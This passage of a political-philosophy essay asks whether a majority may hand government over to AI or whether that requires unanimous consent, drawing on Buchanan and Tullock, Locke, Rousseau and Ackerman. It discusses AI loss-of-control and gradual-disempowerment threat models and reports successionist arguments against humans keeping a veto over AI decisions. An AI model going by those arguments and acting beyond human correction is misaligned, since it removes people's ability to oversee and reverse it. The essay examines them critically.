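A decision about rights can take away most of what a person has, so her external-cost curve stays high under almost every decision rule and falls sharply only near unanimity. She will accept a lot of bargaining to keep something close to a veto, and if she cannot have one, she may prefer to leave the problem unsolved. The zoning rule is an example, because a neighbour's new factory can ruin the value of a house.

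Routine services include police, schools, fire safety and clearing mosquito breeding sites. People lose a lot if nobody organises these things, and less from an unwelcome decision about how to organise them. A voter who thinks the town has hired too many police officers is annoyed and slightly poorer, but she would usually rather risk that than negotiate with every other resident, so a much smaller majority is enough.

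Buchanan and Tullock's account allows a country to have more than two voting rules. The required share of votes rises with the damage a person expects from a decision, and Buchanan and Tullock expect the most damage from decisions that come close to creating or confiscating rights. They also say that limits on what a majority can do may substitute for requiring a larger one. If every law has to treat all citizens alike, or if people pay for public services in proportion to their use, a majority has fewer ways to exploit those who lose the vote.

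Handing some decisions to AI resembles providing a routine service. An AI system that writes bus timetables may inconvenience people but does not change their rights, whereas one that makes final decisions on property, punishment and citizenship could change all of them. Supporters of such a handover might try to reduce the required majority by binding the AI system to treat everyone alike. A voter should give that limit weight only if somebody could still enforce it after the handover.

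Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people have settled who holds which rights before they choose any voting rules, since otherwise "we do not really know what individuals we are discussing". They give no cost curve for that first settlement. Their categories are therefore hard to apply to a proposal to give digital minds votes, because it would change who calculates the costs of each voting rule.

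### A long chain of choices

The cost curves show what a person would give up to avoid endless bargaining, but they do not fully explain why she would accept losing votes. To explain this, Buchanan and Tullock assume that each collective decision is one of a long series, and that nobody can predict who will win which. She expects to be in the majority on some issues and in the minority on others. She can then compare what she gains when she wins with what she loses when she loses, without comparing her gains with another person's losses. If everyone makes this calculation and expects to come out ahead, they can all agree to let majorities decide.

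Suppose a voter expects a hundred separate votes on local projects. She has a 60 per cent chance of winning each one, gaining 10 kronor if she wins and losing 10 if she loses. Her average total gain is 200 kronor, and the chance that she ends up worse off is only about 2 per cent. Now suppose there is one vote, with the same 60 per cent chance, in which she gains or loses 1,000 kronor. Her average gain is still 200, but she has a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The majority rule and the odds are the same, but she no longer has other votes in which wins could offset a loss.

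That protection also depends on the votes being independent. If the same 60 people win every time, the other 40 are no better off with a hundred votes than with one. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed classes, races or religions when one side already has the upper hand. The analysis can apply to a varied society as long as people move between groups and coalitions keep changing. They also list six conditions that would have to hold before someone supported a rule designed to favour her own side, and they doubt that all six could hold at once.

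A series of votes also protects minorities by letting people trade votes. In chapter 10, *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock describe a township of a hundred farmers, where each stretch of local road serves only four or five of them. If the farmers voted on each repair separately and followed only their own interests, about 95 would vote against each one and no road would be repaired. If they can promise to support each other's repairs, the roads get repaired, but too much, because each coalition of 51 makes the other 49 help pay.

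Vote trading matters most to people who care intensely about one issue. In a legislature, a minority facing a disastrous law can offer its votes on other questions to members who only mildly favour that law. In a single referendum it has no other votes to offer, and a passionate opponent counts for no more than a supporter who barely cares. A world referendum on a handover would have this defect, so two billion people who dreaded the result could lose to three billion who thought it might be convenient.

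Whether a handover to AI can be treated as one decision in a series depends largely on whether people could reverse it. If they could not, the losers would have no later wins to offset their loss.

A successionist could reply that the chain would continue under AI rule, since AI systems would make thousands of decisions and each person would like some and dislike others. This is reasonable if the systems are impartial and their mistakes are unrelated. But a flaw in their values would probably affect many decisions in the same direction. Together, those decisions would be closer to the single vote with 1,000 kronor at stake than to the hundred small ones, and people would no longer have votes to trade for protection.

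### Who chooses the rule for choosing rules

Choosing a voting rule is itself a collective decision, so a group needs a rule for making it. Suppose supporters of a handover propose that 60 per cent of the world's people should be enough to approve it. Opponents ask who decided that, so the supporters hold a vote on the threshold, and 60 per cent approve it. The opponents can then ask why 60 per cent was enough in that vote, and another vote would raise the same question.

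Buchanan and Tullock recognise that choosing a decision rule leads to an infinite regress, because that choice needs a rule too. In the first chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* they call unanimity at the ultimate constitutional stage "one means of escape". If everyone agrees to a rule, nobody can complain that others imposed it. Later, in the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they assume unanimity "without elaboration".

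Buchanan and Tullock therefore do not derive constitutional unanimity from the two curves. If they had applied the curves to the constitutional stage, hold-outs and bargaining would have counted against unanimity there too. They argue instead that people should find it much easier to agree on general rules than on particular decisions. Players discussing the rules before a game do not know which rule will help them in a given round, so each has a reason to want a good game for the average player. The players may still disagree about how a rule would work in practice, but Buchanan and Tullock expect discussion to settle such disagreements.

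In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, unanimity is both a possible voting rule and the test of whether a change makes everyone better off. People may reasonably reject it as a rule for everyday business because it is so slow, but it remains the test even when a group votes by majority. Buchanan and Tullock accept that a well-designed constitution will allow some decisions that fail this test. They call majority rule a "practical expedient", justified by the bargaining it saves, and do not claim that it produces better decisions.

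Their assumption could be false. In a footnote to *The Rule of Unanimity*, they concede that sharp differences between people might prevent unanimity even at the constitutional stage, and they name no smaller majority that would suffice instead. A group could still adopt a decision rule without unanimity, as the founders of real constitutions have done. But the people who rejected the rule would not have consented to later majority decisions made under it, and supporters of a handover could not use the theory to claim that they had.

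## The case that a handover is a choice of rules and needs everyone's consent

A person can accept everything Buchanan and Tullock wrote about majorities and still deny that a majority may cede the world to AI. Her argument, which applies their theory to a case they did not discuss, has six premises:

1. A choice about who will make later collective decisions is a choice of rules.
2. A handover is a choice about who will make the most important later decisions.
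3. A majority may choose for everyone only if everyone has agreed to let majorities make choices of that kind.
4. People have good reason to agree to that only if they can expect later wins to make up for their losses, and if they could bear any single loss.
5. A handover may leave people with no later votes to win, and the possible loss to someone who opposes it has no clear ceiling.
6. The people of the world have never agreed to let a majority decide on a handover.

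She concludes that a handover needs the agreement of everyone whom the AI systems would govern.

The third and sixth premises would be enough on their own to reach the conclusion. The rest deal with two likely replies. A supporter of the handover might say that people already accept majority rule, so their consent covers this vote as well. According to the first two premises, however, people who let a majority set policy have not agreed to let it replace the voters. The supporter might instead say that people would accept a majority vote on a handover if asked, but the fourth and fifth premises give them a reason to refuse.

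### What people would be choosing

Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, recounts that Buchanan liked to explain the choice of rules with poker. One can extend the comparison to a handover. A player who lets a friend play one hand for him is still playing the same game. If the players let the friend decide from now on which hands win, they have changed the game, even if he changes no rules for the first hour.

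Vanberg also describes the influence of Rutledge Vining, Buchanan's colleague at the University of Virginia. Vining insisted that people can use politics only to choose rules, not results such as the distribution of income, and must then live with what follows. Supporters of a handover tend to promise results, such as wiser government or cures for diseases, but voters would only be choosing who decides.

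Keeping the old constitution on paper would not change this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a state where people are nominally sovereign, but AI systems do much of the work of carrying out the law and citizens struggle to understand or criticise what their government does. It compares such a state to one that is funded by rents instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares a person in command of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to a fern in command of General Motors. A bylaw might oblige the company to do what the fern wants, but Aguirre wonders how long that bylaw would last.

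The second premise may seem too broad. A parliament that creates an independent central bank also changes who makes later decisions, yet it doesn't need unanimous consent. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that such delegation works because the legislature can watch the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. The opponent of a handover can therefore reply that parliament keeps final authority over interest rates. This is a good answer, but it makes her argument depend less on who decides and more on whether people can undo the arrangement. If they could really revoke a handover at any time, it would be much harder to call it a change of rules.

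### No later votes, and no clear ceiling

Buchanan and Tullock's voter accepts defeats because she expects a long series of decisions. A handover ends that series only if it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. They could be numerous and rich and still meet this definition. Under it, an AI system that takes over a human job has not disempowered anyone if people can still revise the arrangement.

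Refusing a handover is easier to reverse than agreeing to one. If people refuse this year, they can vote again in ten years with better evidence. Aguirre similarly argues that people who wait to build superintelligence until it is safe will still get most of the benefits, while people who rush could lose everything.

Waiting does harm, though. Roughly sixty million people die every year, and a second vote would come too late for those whom an AI-run world might have cured. Humanity could also destroy itself in the meantime. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this second reason for accepting some risk from AI. Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and he puts his own at 2 per cent.

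Häggström declines to give his own figure, but the idea shows why a majority vote is troubling even when nobody is misinformed. Suppose everyone agrees that a handover has a 1 per cent chance of killing all humans. Sixty people in a hundred would accept up to 2 per cent for the benefits, and the other forty would accept no more than one in a million. If the sixty win the vote, the forty must run a risk ten thousand times larger than the most they would accept. Häggström adds that small risks accumulate. If each new AI model had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models.

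One can object that the loss has a ceiling, since a person cannot lose more than everything she has, and that parliaments already risk people's lives by majority vote when they go to war. Perhaps a permanent handover could be worse than death for some people, but the argument for unanimity only requires a loss so large that no later wins could make up for it. The objection about war is harder to answer. A defender of unanimity can reply that the survivors of a war can vote out the government that started it, and that many wars should have needed more consent than they got.

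Häggström describes a precedent for imposing this kind of risk on everyone. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. The project went ahead with the test. Hardly anyone outside the project knew of the risk, let alone agreed to it. The example gives little support to majority rule, because no majority approved the test either.

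### One unanimous act

The third premise is much older than Buchanan and Tullock. John Locke defended it in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), and Jean-Jacques Rousseau in *The Social Contract* (1762). Both held that a majority can bind other people only because everyone once agreed that it could.

Rousseau argues for unanimity by considering something close to a handover. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had claimed that a people can give itself to a king. In book I, chapter 5, Rousseau answers that a people must exist before it can give itself to anyone. He then asks why the minority should obey if the choice of king was not unanimous. A hundred men who want a master, he argues, have no right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. Majority voting is itself a convention, so people must have agreed to it unanimously at least once. The passage reads much the same with an AI system in the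 king's place.

In Locke's version, in sections 95 to 99, nobody comes under political power without his own consent, but people who agree to form a community also agree that its majority will act for all of them. He argues that a community has to act as one body, and that it would fall apart almost at once if it waited for every member's consent, because illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who come disagree. In section 99 he allows the founders to expressly require more than a majority. He also says that they give the majority the power necessary for the purposes for which they united. An opponent of a handover could rely on that limit, since few people would join a political community in order to stop governing it.

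Neither Locke nor Rousseau let dissenters veto the founding. In Locke's account, people who decline to join remain as free as they were, so the founders do them no wrong. Rousseau writes in book IV, chapter 2, that opponents of the social contract do not invalidate it but stay outside it, as foreigners among citizens. Original unanimity is fairly easy to reach on these terms, because anyone who disagrees isn't a founder.

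People who arrive later have a similar choice. Locke thought that a person tacitly consents to a government's laws by owning land in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. Someone who has consented only tacitly can give up his land and leave, to join another commonwealth or start one on unclaimed land. Rousseau counted residence as consent once a state exists. In a footnote he limited this to free states, since elsewhere family, property or the lack of any refuge may keep a person in a country against his will.

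After a handover of the whole world, people would have no other commonwealth or unclaimed land to move to, and a foreigner among citizens would live under the same AI systems as everyone else. By the reasoning in Rousseau's footnote, staying on Earth could not count as consent. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already ridiculed tacit consent in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor peasant, who cannot afford to emigrate, to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

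Locke and Rousseau never had to say what happens when dissenters cannot stay out. One could conclude that each dissenter then needs a veto, or that supporters must first provide a real exit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions an attempt in 2015 to found a religion called Way of the Future, devoted to worshipping a Godhead based on AI. By Locke's argument, its members could have let an AI system run their lives without anyone else's permission, as long as everyone else stayed as free as before. Successionists could in principle found a country on these terms. Its neighbours might doubt that they would stay as free with a far more capable government next door, but if that doubt could be removed, successionists would need consent only from those who joined.

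Rousseau also gives this case less support than he first appears to. In the same chapter of book IV, he gives two rules for majorities within an existing state. The graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority needed. The first rule favours a very high threshold for a handover, though not quite everyone's agreement. A supporter of the handover who believed that humanity had little time left would appeal to the second.

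### Agreement that people would give

Hypothetical agreement is a theorist's conclusion about what people would do if they were rational or better informed, whereas actual agreement is something they do. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree if he could. Once the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon can no longer appeal to what he would have said.

Buchanan used hypothetical agreement in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He imagined people without law, unequal in strength, who spend much of their effort taking things from each other and guarding what they have. All of them could gain by agreeing to disarm, but the terms would depend on how well each would do without an agreement. He accepted that the terms could be harsh, and that the weak might even agree to work for the strong. Since nobody alive signed such a contract, he asked whether people's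 present rights roughly match what they could expect if everyone renegotiated.

A successionist could adapt this into a case for a handover. If AI systems become much stronger than people, a person who imagines renegotiating with them afterwards should expect very little, so it would be rational for her to accept the best terms available now. The theorist could then claim that all rational people have in effect agreed to a handover, although nobody has voted for it. This alarming possibility is the main objection to hypothetical consent.

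Buchanan's reply, in *The Limits of Liberty*, was that an outcome is good if it emerges from people's free agreement, and that an outside observer has no independent way to tell whether it is good. Vanberg traces this individualism to a 1949 paper in which Buchanan wrote that the state "has no ends other than those of its individual members". Buchanan later summarised Wicksell's lesson as a warning to economists to stop giving advice as if they worked for a benevolent despot. A theorist who approves a handover to AI on behalf of people who have not been asked is giving that kind of advice.

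In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock say a theorist can offer a proposal only as a hypothesis that everyone could gain from it, and that the test is unanimous agreement. A majority vote can't test this, because supporters who need only a majority have no reason to make the compromises that would win over everyone else. If 60 per cent of the world voted for a handover, that wouldn't be evidence that the other 40 per cent stood to gain.

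This seems a sufficient answer to the lone theorist. Someone else could argue just as confidently that all rational people would refuse, and the way to find out is to ask them. Rost cites a related warning from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that a person has a right to be in charge because he knows more. Even if the AI systems were sure to decide better than people, that would not mean people had agreed to obey them.

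But Buchanan's reply also weakens his own theory, because existing constitutions never had everyone's actual agreement either, and the person who weighs the costs of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* is imaginary. If imagined agreement can justify a parliament, a successionist can ask why it can't justify a handover. If actual agreement is required, parliaments also lack the consent that was supposed to justify them.

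Perhaps the best way out is to treat both as hypotheses and ask when people can test them. If a country wrongly assumes that its citizens accept majority rule, it will learn of its mistake when they protest, emigrate or demand a new constitution, and it can then change course. People can test the case for an irreversible handover only before it happens, so they have much more reason to insist on actual agreement. This defence again depends on the handover being irreversible.

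Actual agreement can also be flawed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) holds that political legitimacy rests on informed consent and that the rules must be evident to everyone. It therefore objects to replacing votes with an AI system that infers what people want, because hardly anyone could understand how the system weighs their views. A unanimous vote for a handover might have the same flaw if nobody understood what the AI systems would do with their power.

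A supporter could answer that patients consent to operations they don't understand. This is sensible because patients can find out how earlier patients fared. Rost discusses a similar theory of authority by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to follow the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. AI systems could build a record by running companies or cities, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, but they could not have a record of governing a world that has no way to remove them.

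### Who asks for humanity's consent

Rost writes that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent", and cites two works, including an essay by Aguirre. His reference list gives the essay a subtitle describing such development as theft, but its actual subtitle is about closing "the gates" to superintelligence. Aguirre's wording is milder. He thinks people may eventually choose to build AI systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, and that humanity as a whole should make this "momentous and irreversible decision" deliberately. He also calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the discussion, but does not say what share of humanity would have to approve.

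The other work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it, which would threaten humanity's survival. Their argument is about danger, which a unanimous vote would not reduce.

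Other demands for consent also stop short of a veto. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence had more than 133,000 signatories by Rost's count. As quoted in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which calls it naive, the statement asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of acting "without the consent of the people", but it also doesn't say how many people would have to consent.

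Häggström comes closest to examining the threshold. His paper opens with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. But Häggström does not think each of them should have a veto, because that would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He wants "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he thinks would require elections fought mainly over AI risk and an electorate that understands it.

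These writers therefore give more support to the claim that the decision belongs to everyone than to the claim that each person may block it. The first claim, though weaker, would still rule out a handover by one country. Aguirre points out that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. American voters cannot consent to that on China's behalf.

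Most of these demands concern building superintelligence, while successionists usually discuss what to do once a worthy AI exists. The difference affects when people would have to vote. Aguirre argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, so people will either grant it power or see it take power. If he is right, a company that builds one has already forced everyone to trust it, and a later world vote on a handover would come too late for anyone's refusal to count.

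## The case that a handover is ordinary policy that majorities may decide

Someone can accept the two-stage theory and still deny that a handover belongs to the constitutional stage. She might argue that parliaments already leave most decisions to others. They let a central bank set interest rates, an agency approve medicines and judges settle disputes, and they arrange most of this by simple majority. If an AI system could set interest rates better than the central bank, a parliament could surely give it that job by the same kind of vote, and then the next job. On this view a handover is just a great deal of delegation, which citizens already accepted when they agreed to be governed by a parliament.

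Bentham's Bulldog supports this view with three comparisons. Representative democracy is already "in some sense, a form of handoff", because voters give their power to the people they elect. Each generation passes power to the next without deciding to. A country that gave digital minds the vote would be extending rights to beings with interests, which he considers "squarely in accordance with the norms of the liberal tradition".

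How far each comparison holds depends mostly on who chooses the people or systems in power, and on who can take the power back.

### Delegates and representatives

The Bank of England fits the supporter's argument well. Parliament gave it control of interest rates by an ordinary act in 1998, the government chooses most of the committee that sets them, and a simple majority could repeal the act. The Treasury can also overrule the committee in an extreme economic emergency.

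The European Central Bank is much harder to overrule. National governments choose its leaders, but changing its mandate would take a new treaty ratified by every member state, as creating the bank did. When Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the other governments had to offer Denmark exemptions, including one from the common currency, before voters approved it in a second referendum. The bank that is harder to control thus needed more agreement at the start. Two banks don't prove a rule, but Buchanan and Tullock's theory would predict this pattern, and an irrevocable handover would put AI much further beyond governments' control than the European bank is.

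Voters can remove an elected representative fairly easily. If an AI president served four years, faced human voters again and left office if it lost, the theory would give no reason to require a unanimous vote to elect it.

Bentham's Bulldog recommends something weaker for early handovers, a legal process "analogous to a constitutional convention" through which humans could retake control. In the United States, two thirds of the state legislatures must ask for such a convention and three quarters of the states must ratify whatever it proposes, so thirteen states can block any change. No such convention has met since the Constitution took effect. If a simple majority could hand over power but taking it back required three quarters, one narrow vote would bind many later majorities. The handover would be ordinary policy only if an equally small majority could reverse it and the AI systems would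 have to comply.

His other arguments are hard to reconcile with letting people reverse a handover. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a rank amateur veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. He also expects AI systems to do much of their good by correcting moral errors that people are unwilling to correct, possibly including the neglect of wild animals' suffering. A majority with a real power of reversal would probably use it against those corrections. Forethought, the research group that hosted him as a visiting scholar, interviewed him on topics including whether people should be able to take back control or should "tie ourselves to the mast". If people can't take back control, the comparison with elected representatives fails.

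He responds to worries about irreversibility by writing that it isn't obvious that human power which might later pass to AI is less risky than AI power which might later pass to humans. That would be fair if both transfers were equally easy, but people can reverse a decision to keep power much more easily than a decision to hand it over.

### The next generation

The comparison with the next generation is stronger in one respect, because old people can't take power back from the young and didn't select them. Yet hardly anyone thinks the young need unanimous permission to take over. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people would generally oppose locking in present values against their successors. So people accept at least one permanent loss of power without having voted for it.

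However, nobody votes to make people lose power as they grow old. External costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense come from collective decisions, and aging isn't one. The comparison shows that people can reasonably accept a loss of power they cannot avoid, but a majority that voted for a handover would be imposing an avoidable loss.

A handover could also happen faster than one generation replaces another. Old people keep their votes until they die, and an electorate takes about sixty years to replace itself. In the meantime, young and old live under the same laws and depend on each other's work. After a handover, people could lose control within their own lifetimes and would have none to pass on to their children.

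Bentham's Bulldog also mentions a chief executive who steps down for a more competent successor whose values differ somewhat from his own. This is another case of delegation, because a board appoints the successor and can dismiss him.

### Votes for digital minds

The history of the vote is supporters' best evidence. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 by an ordinary act, which passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18. Britain did so by ordinary acts in 1918 and 1928. The United States extended the vote by constitutional amendment to black men in 1870, women in 1920 and eighteen-year-olds in 1971. Congress had first tried to lower the voting age by an ordinary statute, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could do this only for federal elections. In Switzerland, where the change needed a constitutional referendum, about two thirds of the men who voted refused women the federal vote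 in 1959, and about two thirds granted it in 1971.

None of these countries waited for unanimity, although they were all choosing rules in Buchanan and Tullock's sense. Strictly applied, the theory seems to imply that one Swiss man's objection could rightly have kept every Swiss woman from voting, and most people would sooner give up the theory than accept that. A supporter of votes for digital minds can add that refusing them the vote today may look just as bad in fifty years.

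A defender of the theory can answer that Swiss women already lived under Swiss law, so they belonged to the group whose agreement counted, and the men had no right to settle the matter alone. That is a good answer, but it also seems to imply that the agreement of digital minds should count if they exist, have interests and live under human laws.

The analogy is weaker on numbers. Giving women the vote was a one-time change that roughly doubled the electorate, but a company could copy a digital mind as many times as it could pay for the computers, so whoever paid would in effect be appointing voters. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and warns against taking the number literally. Far fewer would be enough to outvote humans. Two digital minds for every human would leave humans with a third of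 the votes, and nine could meet a 90 per cent requirement even if every human voted no.

Humans could not easily take voting rights back from digital minds, since a digital majority would have to agree to give up its own votes. Those rights would therefore be much harder to revoke than the Bank of England's powers, although the same kind of statute might create both.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that in a world with very many digital minds, the only way to prevent a handover would be to disenfranchise them. This is a serious objection once the minds exist. Before that, people can still decide how many to create, and someone who fears being outvoted may reasonably ask for a limit. A legislature could also have one chamber for humans and one for digital minds, and require both to pass every law. Federal states do something similar to keep large provinces from outvoting small ones. Digital minds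 would then have political rights without being able to override all of humanity, though Bentham's Bulldog would presumably object that humans could still block the moral reforms he cares about.

### Calling it policy

Buchanan and Tullock's work already contains a reply to the claim that a handover is ordinary policy. They argue that a measure that could change basic rights needs something close to unanimity, regardless of what the bill is called.

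Control over the legal system is a clear example, and Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to include it. Judges decide who owns a house, what a contract means and whether a prisoner goes free. A statute that gave all final judgments to AI systems would affect nearly every right people have, even if its sponsors presented it as a way to reduce waiting times for hearings.

Its sponsors could require the AI judges to follow the existing bill of rights, so that no right changed on paper. The AI judges would still decide what those rights meant, and people would need a way to correct a bad interpretation. If a human court could overturn the judgments, the statute might well be routine. Without such a check, a voter would have to consider the worst that the AI judges could do to her.

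A supporter might reply that parliaments change rights by majority all the time. For example, a simple majority can take people's houses to make way for a railway. Buchanan and Tullock's theory is a standard for judging such laws, so parliaments don't refute it by passing them. The owner of a demolished house can also go to court or vote against the government, and a handover could remove both remedies.

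This reply works best against one large statute, but a handover might never take that form.

### Many small delegations

Suppose a parliament lets AI systems assess tax returns one year and settle small claims the next. Later it lets them draft regulations, plan police patrols and advise ministers. Each law passes by a modest majority after a sensible debate, and none changes a basic right. Twenty years later the ministers can no longer understand the advice they receive, and nobody remembers how to run the tax office without AI. A series of lawful votes has transferred power to AI, although no voter ever chose that result.

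The formula used earlier to illustrate the cost curves shows how this escapes Buchanan and Tullock's safeguards. Twenty-five delegations, each with a possible loss of 4, have a total possible loss of 100. If parliament votes on them separately, each needs only 51 per cent, although a voter who saw them as one package would want a majority of 91 per cent. The total could exceed 100, because AI systems that run the courts and the police can do more harm together than separately.

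*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how such a series could happen without anyone planning it. People influence economies and governments explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

People have a lot of influence over the economy as workers and consumers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. AI could weaken that influence. Closely supervising AI systems slows a company's decisions, so competition pushes companies to supervise them less. Companies can also copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they owe it no minimum wage or social security contributions. Employers and students who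 expect this invest less in human skills, which makes human workers even less competitive. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.

Governments face a similar change. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they depended on them. Wilbin quotes David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, as saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying against limits on it, and people who have lost their wages have less to spend campaigning for those limits.

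There are reasons to doubt this prediction. Labour's share of American output stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century despite tractors, assembly lines and computers. The paper's answer is that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI might do nearly all cognitive work. A slow handover probably depends more on whether that claim is true than on any law a parliament passes.

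Delegation to AI can grow quickly, as a recent figure from the AI company Anthropic suggests. The company rated its model Claude as having "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic also disclosed that each week its monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work for further review and sends about 50 of them to humans.

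The 26 per cent figure is weak evidence about societies in general, because it comes from a single company that builds AI and has strong reasons to use it, and because it measures who does the work rather than who sets the goals. But if a legislature had begun debating a limit in February and taken six months, the situation would have changed completely before it voted.

No public vote covered any of this. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes the company as saying it published because "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI development. That information is useful, but it doesn't give the public a say. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that private firms already make decisions of constitutional consequence behind closed doors. One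 of her examples is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one firm made the decision alone. If she is right, part of a gradual handover might happen without even a majority's approval.

### When policies become a change of rules

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, has studied how a constitution can change without a formal amendment. In *We the People*, whose first volume appeared in 1991, he distinguishes normal politics, in which officials make policy with limited attention from most citizens, from "higher lawmaking", in which a mobilised public changes the fundamental rules.

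Ackerman's main example is the New Deal. In 1935 and 1936 the Supreme Court struck down several of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic laws because they exceeded the government's powers. Roosevelt then won 46 of the 48 states in the 1936 election, and from 1937 the Court began to uphold similar laws. The federal government had gained lasting powers over the economy without any change to the Constitution's text. In Ackerman's view the public had authorised the change, because a movement had announced that it wanted fundamental reform, made definite proposals, defended them against serious opposition through more than one election, and finally won over the courts.

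Supporters of majority rule can cite Ackerman, who points out that even the founders broke the existing rules. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen state legislatures to approve any amendment, but the convention of 1787 declared that nine state conventions would be enough to ratify its new constitution. If a movement for a handover won several elections fought mainly on that issue, it could claim the kind of authority that Ackerman attributes to the New Deal, even if tens of millions of people still opposed it.

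Buchanan and Tullock could reply that the people who voted against Roosevelt hadn't agreed to the new rules. But those voters could still win later. Roosevelt's opponents took control of Congress in the 1946 elections and cut back his labour law the following year. Defeated opponents of a handover might have no such chance, so Ackerman's account is most persuasive for changes that a later movement could reverse in the same way.

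A handover through many small delegations would fail Ackerman's test. Nobody would have proposed it, no election would have been decided on it, and its opponents would never have had a chance to organise against it before a vote. People who voted to let AI systems check tax returns would not have given a mandate for AI government. But his account is mainly about when the public has authorised new rules, so judging whether the rules have already changed without anyone's approval requires a different test.

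Buchanan recognised that this can happen. In *Democracy in Deficit* (1977), he and Richard Wagner argued that American governments had long treated balanced budgets as an unwritten constitutional rule, until politicians influenced by the economist John Maynard Keynes abandoned it. Economists may dispute that history, but it resembles a slow handover in that each budget was an ordinary decision and together the budgets removed the rule.

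One possible test is whether a majority could end every delegation to AI tomorrow without unbearable hardship, and whether the AI systems would comply. If so, the delegations are still policy. If not, they have become a change of rules, and their supporters can no longer justify them by pointing to the majority that passed each one. No modern country could give up electricity either, but dependence on AI becomes a change of rules when people can't withdraw its power to make decisions about them.

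People may learn the result of this test too late, but a parliament could reduce that risk by giving every delegation an expiry date. Stanger describes small AI systems that a library or historical society would run under a charter of, say, three years, after which the system is retired unless the board renews it. Renewal could still become automatic if the institution had forgotten how to work without the system. A parliament would therefore also need to practise working without AI, for example by running a tax office or a court without it for a month each year to see whether the work got done. If the staff couldn't manage, the next delegation would no longer be a small one, and parliament should judge it together with all the earlier ones. Under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, it would then need the same level of agreement as the whole handover.

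### If only quality matters

Some supporters think questions about consent are misplaced. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that democratic participation has value apart from its results. Few people object to children being unable to vote, he points out, and nobody thinks the public must have a say before researchers decide which cancer treatments to develop. Even if losing the vote is a real harm, he argues, a handover might benefit billions of digital beings for each human who loses it.

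The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if people can make the future much better with a fairly small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do it. People may one day be able to design artificial creatures who would live better lives than humans do. He concludes that humanity should then arrange its own extinction so that the planet's resources can support those creatures instead.

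Neither argument supports majority rule in particular. If only the quality of the decisions matters, a handover that 5 per cent of people support could be as legitimate as one that 60 per cent support. Someone who argues this way is no longer defending the claim that a handover is ordinary policy, and would need a separate reason for holding a vote at all.

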